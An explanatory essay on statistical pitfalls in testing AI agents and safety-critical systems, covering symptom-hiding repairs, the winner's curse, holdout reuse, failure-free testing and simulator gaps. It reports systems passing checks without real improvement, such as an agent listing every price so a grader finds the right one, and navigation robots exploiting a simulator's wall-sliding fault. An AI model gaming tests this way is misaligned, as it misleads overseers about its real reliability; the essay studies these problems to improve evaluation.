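The change may remove the cause of a failure or only the symptom that the test detects. In the shop's test, a program searches the agent's replies for the amounts the customer asked about. Suppose the agent makes the right exchange but quotes the saving for the wrong version of the office chair. The developers could remove the cause by correcting how the agent looks up product versions. Or they might notice that the right amount is missing from the reply and tell the agent to list the amounts for all versions. The program would then find the right amount, although Mei Davis still couldn't tell which one applied to her. The agent would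 pass the task after either change, and the developers could make the second in good faith.

The alignment example gives a sense of how much depends on this. Suppose the developers repair every candidate that fails until it passes, and that a share $c$ of their repairs to misaligned models remove the cause. Ten candidates in a hundred were aligned from the start and stay so. Of the ninety misaligned candidates, nine passed the first time, so nobody repaired them, and 81 failed. Everything passes in the end, so the share of passing models that are aligned is

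$$0.10 + 0.81c.$$

If every repair hides a symptom, the result is 10%, the same as for training against an easily evaded test. If about half of the repairs remove the cause, it is 50%, the same as for discarding failures, and if 80% do, it is about 75%. So repair can do better than selection, and it discards fewer candidates. But the developers can't learn $c$, the share of repairs that remove the cause, from the passes, because a system can pass after either kind of repair. They need new tasks that provoke the same fault in another form, and someone has to read the replies. For example, a customer could ask about the price of a different product with several versions.

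### Why the winning score is too high

Even if no repair hides a symptom, choosing a system by its score makes that score misleading. Each score is the system's true pass rate plus an error from the particular trials, and the highest score is likely to include an error in the system's favour.

If ten systems are equally good and their errors are independent and roughly normal, the best score will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. A *standard error* is the typical size of the chance error in a score. For a system with a true rate of 80% on fifty tasks it is 5.7 points, so the winner of ten such systems scores about 88% on average. With 500 tasks it is 1.8 points, and the winner scores about 83%. (A company that tries several private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and publishes the best score gets the same kind of boost.)

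*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the effect for decisions of all kinds. It is largest when the candidates are equally good. If one is much better, it tends to win on merit, and luck contributes less to its lead, as *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) shows mathematically. Picking the top scorer is usually still the right choice, but it is a mistake to quote its winning score as an estimate of its true rate.

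Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in an automated repair loop. A small language model started with a one-sentence instruction for a task, such as sorting questions by type. In each round it read four failures and wrote four new versions of the instruction. A program scored the versions on a *selection set*, a fixed group of test items, and the best version replaced the current instruction if it scored higher. Hu and Tang ran the loop for up to twenty rounds, then scored the resulting instruction on 600 held-out items.

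The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on held-out items when the selection set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. The model read failures from a separate pool, so it couldn't have tailored its repairs to the items that decided the score, and choosing by the score was enough to produce the gap. The shop's developers read failures on the same tasks they used for the retest, which gave them another way to fit their agent to the test.

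Some of the improvement was real. On question sorting, the smaller of two models gained 14 points of held-out accuracy with 16 selection items and 24 points with 256. On a set of bank customers' queries, the loop raised its score on the 16 selection items by 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy didn't measurably change. In runs where Hu and Tang checked every candidate, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites after the first round were better than the instruction they would have replaced.

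A stricter rule for accepting changes didn't help over whole runs. With 16 items, requiring each improvement to be statistically significant reduced the real gain on question sorting by 7 to 12 points, because the loop also rejected good changes. Leaving the loop unchanged and checking its results separately worked better. Hu and Tang scored the first and the latest instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used. This removed the average bias from the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still too large to confirm a small improvement, which would take a few hundred items.

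Statisticians can also correct a winning score. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, adjust the winner's confidence interval for the amount of selection bias, even when the candidates' errors are related. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a way to estimate how well a whole tuning and selection procedure performs on new data. Their method takes a fixed shortlist of candidates and a pool of items not used in tuning. It repeatedly splits the pool, weights the candidates by their scores on one part, and measures them on the other. Both approaches need a record of the losing candidates, which teams don't provide when they report only the winner.

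Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. It covers both of the problems described so far. The first is that picking the highest of several noisy scores selects partly for luck. Hu and Tang use the term *regressional Goodhart* for a loop that gets worse while every change it accepts appears to be a gain. A larger test reduces this problem. The second is that after a system is changed to suit the test, passing may no longer show that the system is good, and adding more items of the same kind won't fix that. Drawing fresh candidates and taking the first that passes avoids the second problem, because the candidates don't depend on the test.

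### What each score reveals about the test

Developers who use one test set many times gradually learn about its particular items, even if they see only scores. Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an extreme case in *The Ladder*. In a machine learning competition, the host keeps the correct answers secret and returns a score for each submission. A contestant submits many sheets of random yes-or-no answers and keeps those that score above 50%. For each question, she then takes the majority answer among the sheets she kept.

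She knows nothing about the subject, but each sheet she kept matches the secret answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. Her score on the competition's questions rises well above 50%, though she would still get only about half of any other questions right.

The danger comes from choosing later submissions in response to earlier scores, which statisticians call *adaptive* reuse. If a contestant chooses all $k$ submissions before seeing any scores, the largest error among their scores on $n$ items grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. If she uses earlier scores to choose later submissions, the error can grow as $\sqrt{k/n}$. Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the first expression by 1.7 and the second by 10.

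This can happen without an attacker. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation of an analyst following a common routine. She has 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 attributes and a label. She looks for attributes that correlate with the label in the training data, checks each against the held-out data, and builds a classifier from the 500 strongest whose correlations agree in both sets. The labels were random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%, but hers scored over 63% on both sets. Because she had used the held-out data to choose attributes, it no longer gave an independent measure of accuracy.

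Their remedy, the *reusable holdout*, puts a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the held-out data. For each question, the program compares the average on the training data with the average on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns little about the held-out data except that the averages are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out average with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. The program also adds noise to the threshold, so that no answer depends much on any single held-out example.

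Under these rules, the number of questions the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them use up the budget. In the simulation with random labels, the program reported the classifier's accuracy correctly to within its tolerance of about four points. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings than their proof requires, so the guarantee did not cover that result. The proof also requires a large held-out set, whose size grows with $1/\tau^2$, where $\tau$ is the error the analyst can tolerate. For an error of five points, that factor is 400, and several other factors increase the required size further, so the method is of little use to a team with fifty tasks.

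Blum and Hardt's solution is simpler and suits competitions, where only the best score matters. Their Ladder compares each submission's score with the contestant's best published score. If the new score is better by at least a fixed margin, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of five points, the published score can improve only about twenty times, so from most submissions the contestant learns only that the new score didn't beat the old one by the margin. With a well-chosen margin, the error is at most of the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, which barely increases with the number of submissions.

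Blum and Hardt used 1,785 submissions to a real competition run by the company Kaggle to test a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. The ranking came out almost the same as Kaggle's, which had already shown little overfitting. They suggest that contestants who care only about clear improvements already behave as if a Ladder were in place, which may be one reason overfitting to public test sets is sometimes mild. The Ladder's protection weakens when one contestant holds several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

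Both methods limit the information developers get from the test, but repairing a system usually depends on getting as much of it as possible. A failed conversation gives the shop's developers far more information than a score, because it shows what the customer wanted, what the agent did and often what the grading program required. Applying a Ladder to the score would not limit what they learn from the transcripts. The developers can still read as many transcripts as they like if those come from one group of tasks and the pass bar applies to a second group, whose transcripts they never open. If the agent then fails on the second group, they have to look for the fault in the first, where it may not appear.

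## How much failure-free testing a safety claim needs

A fault that causes one failure in a thousand conversations would probably not appear in either of two groups of fifty tasks. A shop may be able to tolerate that. When a failure could kill someone, as with a self-driving car or the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor, testers often allow no failures and ask how long the failure-free run must be. Reliability engineers worked on this question long before anyone tested language models.

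### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability $p$, and the trials are independent. It gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Testers can work out the largest $p$ at which a clean run would still happen 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the *rule of three*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. After 300 such trials the bound is about 1%, and a bound of 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

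The trials must be independent draws from the same mix of cases as in deployment, the system must stay the same throughout, and the testers must notice every failure. At 61 cents a conversation, the shop could run 3,000 trials for about $1,830. But if it ran its twenty tasks 150 times each, the result would apply only to those tasks.

Good systems often fail a test that allows no failures. A system that fails once in 10,000 trials on average is ten times better than a requirement of 1 in 1,000, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials.

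### From trials to miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, applied this calculation to self-driving cars. In 2013, US road traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If every mile carries the same small, independent chance of a death, then showing with 95% confidence that a car does no worse takes

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

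without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

The 275-million-mile figure is a minimum. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and have only a 5% chance of none, so a car must be much safer than human drivers to have a good chance of passing. Confirming a modest improvement takes many more miles. The last column of the table shows how far a car that is truly 20% safer must drive to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it is safer than human drivers.

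| Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without a failure | Miles if the car is 20% safer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The same fleet would take about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. Crashes are more common than deaths, so testing the crash rate takes fewer miles. But a low crash rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate, because the car may crash in different ways from human drivers. Driving after release eventually provides the remaining miles, but it exposes the public to the risk.

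### Failure rates beyond the reach of testing

Two papers from 1993 had already reached a more pessimistic conclusion about aircraft computers and other critical software. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) regrets that Kalra and Paddock mention neither.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a flight system that is allowed a $10^{-9}$ probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of $10^{10}$ hours before it fails, which is more than a million years for one copy, or 114 years for 10,000 copies running together. By the rule of three, a test without failures would have to last three times as long to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than allowed.

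Requirements this strict have a practical basis. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that if a system fails at a rate of once in $10^9$ hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for thirty years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

They also calculate what a tester can predict from a clean run alone. If she starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and sees no failure in $t_0$ hours, their Bayesian model gives

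$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is only 50%. An evaluator could conclude from this test that the system is as likely as not to run for a million more hours without failing only if she essentially believed it before the test.

Finding and repairing faults makes a system more reliable, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early. The remaining faults take longer to find, and repairing each one reduces the failure rate by less. In data from some large systems,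 about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

*Reliability growth models* estimate a program's future reliability from its failures so far. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program whose failure rate per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as its developers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

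Another idea is to have three teams write the program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, at least two fail together about three times in $10^{12}$ runs. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. To show that joint failures are rare enough, a developer has to test for them directly, which takes as long as testing a single program to the same standard.

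Both papers argue that nobody could establish this level of reliability by testing software before release, though neither denies that software can achieve it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, while recognising that it is very difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way. One alternative is to design the surrounding system to depend less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite UK nuclear guidance that assessors should never assume safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

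### Which trials count after a repair

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, started from a real reactor protection system. Because the plant had other defences, the requirement was 99% confidence that the system's probability of failure was below 1 in 1,000 each time the reactor needed to shut down.

They use a *uniform prior*, which treats every failure probability from zero to one as equally likely before the test. After $N$ trials without a failure, the probability that the true rate is above $p_0$ is $(1-p_0)^{N+1}$. With $p_0=0.001$, this falls to 1% at 4,602 trials. If one trial fails, the condition becomes

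$$(1-p_0)^{N+1} + (N+1)\,p_0(1-p_0)^{N} \le 0.01,$$

which takes 6,635 trials in total.

A regulator won't license a reactor system with a known fault, so the developers have to repair it after a failure. One proposal was to treat the repaired system as new and require another 4,602 clean trials. This discards the failure as well as the earlier successes, so it can be less cautious than it sounds. Littlewood and Wright's calculation requires 5,635 further clean trials if the failure came on trial 1,000, which is more than a fresh start would require, but only 2,635 if it came on trial 4,000.

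They prefer a stricter rule based on how likely the system is to get through its next trials without failing. The table compares the two rules. The stricter one requires about a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 trials.

| Failures so far | Total trials, bound on failure rate | Total trials, prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

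Under the uniform prior, the expected failure rate after $r$ failures in $N$ trials is $(r+1)/(N+2)$. The first failure doubles this rate, so $N$ has to roughly double to bring the rate back down. Under this rule, a failure always makes the next required clean run longer than the last, even if the failure comes on the final trial.

In both columns, every earlier trial counts, including the failures. This is right only if the repair left the failure rate unchanged. Littlewood and Wright give no credit for removing a fault, because it may have accounted for only a tiny part of the failure rate. But they acknowledge that a bad repair could make the system much worse, and their model doesn't allow for this. The omission matters more for a system like the shop's agent, because a new instruction is present in every conversation and can cause failures unrelated to the fault it was meant to fix.

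The totals also don't limit the overall chance of a false pass across several attempts. Suppose the true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 and the repairs change nothing. The system passes the first test about 1% of the time. If the developers can continue to 6,635 trials after one failure, its overall chance of passing rises to about 1.6%, compared with 2% if they can start over once. The difference is larger with more attempts or a worse system.

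### Starting with some confidence

Developers usually know something about a system before they test it, since they may have built similar ones or checked parts of the design mathematically. A Bayesian can include this knowledge in the prior, but a complete prior needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people could justify one. When testing produces few or no failures, the unjustified details of the prior can determine the result.

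*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses *conservative Bayesian inference*, which requires much less of the tester. She states only what she can defend, such as 90% confidence that a car has met its engineering goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that least supports the claim she wants to make.

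If the claim is that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, and no one has died in testing, the worst prior puts the 90% exactly at the engineering goal. It puts the other 10% just above the human death rate, where a bad car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. The odds of a good car are then 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. The clean miles only have to multiply the odds by 19/9, so

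$$e^{n(p-\epsilon)} = \frac{19}{9}, \qquad n \approx 69 \text{ million miles},$$

where $p$ is the human death rate per mile and $\epsilon$ is the goal. This is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's distance. With only 10% confidence at the start, the miles have to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million.

Most of the saving therefore depends on justifying the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple backup system that can stop the car safely and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. A good track record is harder to use. In Littlewood and Strigini's model, a developer whose method has succeeded all $n$ times should expect it to succeed again with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Reaching 90% would take eight similar products that had all met the goal, and confirming that they had would take a very long time.

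A single death can outweigh the benefit of starting with high confidence in the car. In one example with a stricter claim, the conservative method requires 3.9 billion miles after one death, while a uniform prior requires about 1.2 billion. After a death, the worst prior is the one that places the whole 90% probability that the car is good at the lowest death rate the tester considers possible, one in $10^{15}$ miles. A death would be almost impossible at that rate, so it is strong evidence against the car being good. The required mileage depends strongly on that minimum, which the tester also has to justify.

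The same method can estimate how much an earlier version's record reduces the testing a new version needs. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the company replaces it with version B. If the tester is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no further miles. If she is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million, and if she is 80% sure, about 170 million. In the worst case, all the remaining probability is on B being slightly more dangerous than human drivers, which A's clean record can't rule out. Littlewood and Wright's totals leave out this extra testing because they assume that no repair does harm.

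A calculation can be cautious in one part and still overstate safety. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for one measure, such as the expected failure rate, can give an overoptimistic answer for another. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) finds a similar problem with failure logs. A safety monitor can fail by braking when there is no danger or by not braking when there is. If the log doesn't record which kind of failure occurred, even a deliberately cautious analysis can make the monitor look safer than it is.

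### Testing the hard cases more often

Most miles are uneventful, so testers can save time by choosing dangerous situations more often than they occur in use and correcting for it afterwards. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. If case $x$ has probability $f(x)$ in deployment and $g(x)$ in the test, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}\,F(x_i),$$

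where $F(x_i)$ is one if the system fails trial $i$ and zero otherwise. If black ice appears on one drive in 1,000 in deployment and on every second drive in the test, each failure on ice counts as 1/500 of a failure.

This can save a lot of testing. Suppose that every death comes from one of a known set of dangerous situations, and that a car meets one every 10,000 miles. Then 275 million miles contain about 27,500 such situations, and the testers could run only those. But they have to know how often the situations occur. If a car actually meets one every 1,000 miles, the bound on its death rate is ten times too low. The testers also have to sample fairly within the set, and any hazard missing from the set goes untested.

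Testers can't assume that a system that handles hard cases will also handle easy ones. Engineers can overload a beam and conclude that it will hold a normal load. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this inference doesn't work for software, because software failures come from particular combinations of events and don't simply increase with stress.

Butler and Finelli use the term *accelerated testing* differently, to mean running trials faster than real time. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait for a failure at their target rate falls to 16 days. A flight control system receives at least ten inputs a second, so at the same test speed the wait is still more than a million years.

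### Clean miles in a simulator

Developers who can't drive hundreds of millions of miles before release can simulate them. According to Zhao and colleagues, the self-driving car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation by 2020. The simulated distance is over 36 times what Kalra and Paddock require to support a claim about the death rate.

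The rule of three bounds the failure rate only for the simulator's mix of cases. Suppose a car fails on one drive in twenty in heavy rain and never otherwise. If 1% of simulated drives have heavy rain, the car fails on 0.05% of all simulated drives and has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure. The testers would then conclude that it fails on fewer than 0.1% of drives (3/3,000), which is true in the simulator. But if 10% of real drives have heavy rain, the car fails on 0.5% of all real drives, five times the bound.

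Littlewood and Wright's reactor trials came from a simulator too. The simulator randomly selected a type of accident, such as a broken pipe, and then details such as the break's size and location, using probabilities meant to match real operation. Everyone involved agreed that these cases were representative, and any safety claim based on the 4,602 trials depends on that agreement. Driving conditions are much harder to model this way, because other drivers react to what the car does.

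Road tests can also depend on simulation. If a safety monitor brakes and there is no crash, that doesn't show whether braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad explain that analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, often with a model of how other road users would have reacted.

Zhao and colleagues give simulation a more limited role, in which clean simulated runs can raise the tester's confidence before road testing but don't count as road miles. How much confidence the tester should gain depends on how often the simulator is wrong. If one simulated run in 10,000 shows a success where the real car would crash, no number of clean runs can rule out a real crash rate of one in 10,000.

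## Simulated and physical tests of the same system

To find out how often a simulator is wrong, researchers run the same cases in the simulator and on real equipment, then compare the results case by case. Cases that pass only in the simulator are the most dangerous, because they can lead someone to release a system that fails in reality. Cases that fail only in the simulator waste time, since developers may repair a fault that the real system doesn't have.

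### The false clearance rate

The *false clearance rate* is the share of cases passed in simulation that fail in deployment:

$$c = P(\text{fails in deployment}\mid\text{passes in simulation}).$$

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, define it this way for AI agents that control household devices. Let $s$ be the share of cases that pass in simulation, and $m$ the share of simulated failures that also fail in deployment. Then

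$$P(\text{fails in deployment}) = s\,c + (1-s)\,m.$$

If every simulated case passes, $s$ is 1, the second term disappears, and the deployed failure rate equals $c$. Simulated trials measure only $s$. An agent that passes every simulated case and has a false clearance rate of 8% will fail in 8% of real cases, however many cases its developers simulate.

Only physical trials can measure $c$. By the rule of three, showing that $c$ is below 1% takes about 300 matched cases that all pass in both settings. The developers would need the same number of physical trials without a simulator.

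Overall agreement between simulated and physical tests is a poor substitute for this measurement. If a robot succeeds in 95% of real cases, a simulator in which every case passes will agree with reality 95% of the time, even though it can't distinguish the cases that succeed from those that fail.

The false clearance rate also applies to only one version of a system. Suppose an agent passes 80% of cases in the simulator. In reality, it fails 5% of those cases and 90% of the rest, so its real failure rate is $0.8\times0.05+0.2\times0.9$, or 22%. The developers then repair the agent until it passes every simulated case. If the repairs remove the real causes of failure, and the repaired cases become as reliable as the others, the real failure rate falls to 5%. If the repairs only work in the simulator, the real failure rate stays at 22%, and the false clearance rate rises from 5% to 22% because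 every case now passes in simulation.

### Four meanings of success

Zhan and colleagues measured false clearances in a real home. They ran fixed sequences of smart-light commands in SimuHome, a public smart-home simulator, and then on real lights controlled through the home-automation software Home Assistant. A camera recorded whether the real lights were on or off. Each session began with a check that the camera could detect the difference. The researchers discarded sessions in which dusk or midday light made this impossible, so that missing evidence would not count as agreement with the simulator.

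All 240 trials with a single light passed in the simulator. The number that passed in the home depended on the meaning of success:

| Meaning of success | Failures in 240 physical trials |
|---|---|
| Completion: the change was in place when the command returned | 240 |
| Reported state: the software gave the right state at the moment of checking | 20 |
| Observable effect: the camera saw the right state at the moment of checking | 42 |
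| Settled outcome: the light was in the right state once things had settled | 0 |

The same trials therefore gave a false clearance rate of 100%, 8%, 18% or 0%. In at least 22 of them, the software reported the right state while the camera still showed the wrong one.

The 18% rate depends heavily on when the researchers checked the lights. The camera showed failures only when a command switched a light off, and only in checks made within a fraction of a second. A test of the same lights with more of its checks made later would have given a lower rate. Scores inside a simulator can also depend on timing. Zhan and colleagues cite a finding by SimuHome's developers that waiting three seconds before scoring raised one agent's success rate at changing lights from 44% to 62%.

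A quarter-second delay in a lamp going out matters if an agent checks once, immediately, and acts on the answer, though few people would mind it. Zhan and colleagues used lights because a mistake would be harmless, but they are concerned about devices such as a space heater on a smart plug, where the agent may have to rely on the reported state alone. They also found much longer delays. When a television came on without a command from the home software, its reported state stayed wrong for at least about 160 seconds in the two clearest measurements.

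Most of these trials used fixed commands, which guarantee that the simulated and physical runs contain the same actions. A live agent can choose different actions in the two settings, which leaves no matched pair to compare. With one agent that planned its steps in advance, all 32 physical trials matched their scenarios. The camera recorded 12 failures at the moment of checking and, again, none after the lights settled. Two other agents departed from the planned scenario more often in simulation, and only 52% to 88% of their runs matched it. Changing the language model and the service that ran it raised the match rate of one of them to 100%.

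### A second simulator and a forecast

Requiring a pass from two simulators would catch more failures if the simulators had different errors. Zhan and colleagues replayed 160 of the light trials in a second public simulator, S5-HES. Its clock advances in steps of a tenth of a second, which is too coarse for the 40 trials with the shortest delay. The other 120 trials had the same results in S5-HES as in SimuHome, and 21 of the trials that passed in both had failed in front of the camera.

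Requiring a pass in both simulators lowered the false clearance rate for observable effects from 18.75% to 17.5%, but only because the second simulator produced no pass-or-fail result for a quarter of the cases. Both simulators missed the same problems, so a pass in the second added no information about them.

Past physical trials were more useful. Zhan and colleagues built a risk profile from 586 of them, some with real devices and some with virtual devices connected to the real home software. The profile gives a separate failure rate for each combination of success definition, command type and device chain. They fixed the profile, then used it to forecast failures for a physical chain they had left out, in which a door sensor triggers a lamp. The passes being examined came from the real home software running with virtual devices, so this part tested the step from software to hardware.

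The forecasts were scored with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of failure and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a success). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always gives 50% scores 0.25. In all eleven sessions, the profile beat a simpler forecast that did not depend on which meaning of success was being predicted. In the last eight sessions, the profile scored 0.088, the simpler forecast 0.200, and a forecaster who trusted every pass, giving each a 1% chance of failure, 0.317.

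But a lookup table of each device's usual delays scored 0.034 in those eight sessions and beat the profile in seven of them. Zhan and colleagues suggest that memorised delays work best when conditions stay constant, as they did here. The researchers controlled the light with curtains and ran all eight sessions in a day. Six of the sessions gave identical results on all twelve trials, so the 96 trials provided much less evidence than 96 independent trials would have.

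The main measurements also come from one home. Zhan and colleagues ran 200 trials at two other sites, an office and a second home, and found no false clearances in completion, reported state or settled outcome. The device connections at those sites update the reported state only after the device confirms the change, so there is no period when the report can be wrong. The cameras there couldn't time events to a fraction of a second, so nobody knows whether the lights also lagged. The 18% false clearance rate therefore applies only to one set of lights checked at particular moments, and the rate in a different home would have to be measured separately.

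### A small car in four kinds of test

A late light leaves open whether the simulator misrepresents what the system perceives or how it moves. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, separated these causes with a small robot car on indoor tracks. They tested it in four ways:

- In a *software* test, both the car and its surroundings are simulated.
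- In a *vehicle-in-the-loop* test, the real car moves, but its driving system receives simulated sensor data.
- In a *mixed-reality* test, the real car uses its real sensors, and a program inserts virtual objects into their data.
- In a *road* test, everything is real, though here the road was a track in a room.

One of the two driving systems compared is a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering and throttle. The other detects obstacles with a depth sensor, plans a path around them and follows it. The table gives the number of runs that ended in a crash or with the car off the track.

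| System and course | Software | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, new room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, hard course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
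| Depth sensor, new room | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The software test produced both false failures and false passes. On the hard course, it failed the camera system every time, though the real car completed the course without trouble. It passed the depth-sensor system every time, though the real car failed half its runs. In the new room, it wrongly passed the camera system on every run.

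Perception explains most of this. The camera network was trained on real images, and the simulated ones looked different. On a common measure of image similarity, where 1 means identical, the simulated images of obstacles scored 0.21 against the real ones, while the mixed-reality images scored 0.93. The opposite happened in the new room. The real background was unfamiliar and probably caused the network to make errors, but the simulator's plain scenery didn't reproduce that background.

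For the depth-sensor system, Lambertenghi and colleagues tested the cause directly by bypassing the sensor and giving the planner the obstacles' true positions. The real car then completed all eight runs on the hard course, as the simulated one did, and the typical distance between their paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres. The real sensor had detected obstacles too late, and the simulator's clean depth data had hidden the problem.

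The simulated car also moved incorrectly. With the same throttle commands, it travelled 30% farther than the real car, and the radius of its left turns was 45% too small. Putting the real car in the loop removed nearly all of these errors, but the camera system still failed every run on the hard course because it was receiving simulated images. Checking only the car's motion would have missed this larger problem.

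Mixed reality matched the road results in every row, but the samples are small. Four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate from about 16% to 84%, so the exact match on the hard course is partly luck. The difference between two failures and four could also be chance. The car was small, the courses were simple and the simulator's graphics were not fully realistic, so the gap may be larger than it would be with an industrial simulator. Mixed reality also needs a real vehicle and a tracked space, so it can't provide the billions of miles that make software simulation attractive. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest using software tests for early coverage and mixed-reality tests for cases where control or perception matters most.

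### Robots that slid along walls

Researchers found in 2019 that a navigation robot could do well in a simulator by relying on a fault in it. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) studied Habitat, a simulator that had just been used for a public competition for navigation programs. They scanned a real laboratory with cardboard obstacles, imported the scan into Habitat, and ran nine programs along the same routes in both places. The tests took 405 runs in each setting and about 40 hours of robot time.

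Almost every program reached its goal nearly every time in the simulator, Habitat, but success rates varied widely in the laboratory. When a simulated robot hit a wall, Habitat let it slide along the surface, as a character does in a video game. The programs had learned through trial and error to take shortcuts by sliding, and their recorded paths sometimes appeared to pass through walls. These shortcuts failed in the laboratory because a real robot stops when its bumper touches a wall.

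Kadian and colleagues introduced the *sim-to-real correlation coefficient* to measure how well a simulator predicts reality. It is the correlation between the programs' simulated and real scores, where 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 means no linear relation. For success rates, it was 0.18. They then tried different simulator settings. With sliding switched off and no random error in the robot's movements, the correlation rose to 0.84. For a second score, which also rewards short paths, it rose from 0.60 to 0.88.

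The best setting for movement error is a little surprising, because real robots do move imprecisely. Kadian and colleagues take it as a sign that their model of the error was wrong. A component that looks more realistic can make a simulator less useful if it models the real effect inaccurately.

They also chose the settings using the same nine programs and the same room that they used to report the improvement. This can inflate the reported correlation, just as picking the highest of many scores inflates the winning score. Nine points also give an imprecise estimate. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.41 to 0.97 around the correlation of 0.84, without allowing for the search over settings. The wall-sliding fault was real and worth fixing, but it was still unknown how well the corrected simulator would predict the performance of new programs in a new room.

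### The right order with the wrong scores

A high correlation between simulated and real scores helps a developer choose between systems, but it doesn't show that any of them will meet a pass threshold in deployment. Adding the same amount to every simulator score, or multiplying every one by the same positive number, leaves the correlation unchanged. Suppose three robots score 90%, 80% and 70% in a simulator, and 50%, 40% and 30% in reality. The correlation is exactly 1 and the ranking is the same, but with a threshold of 85%, the first robot passes in the simulator and then fails half its real tasks.

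After Kadian and colleagues corrected the simulator, five of the 36 pairs of programs still ranked in a different order in simulation than in reality, down from nine. One program had a path-weighted score of 0.58 in reality. The simulator overestimated this score at 0.80 under the competition settings and underestimated it at 0.44 after the correction.

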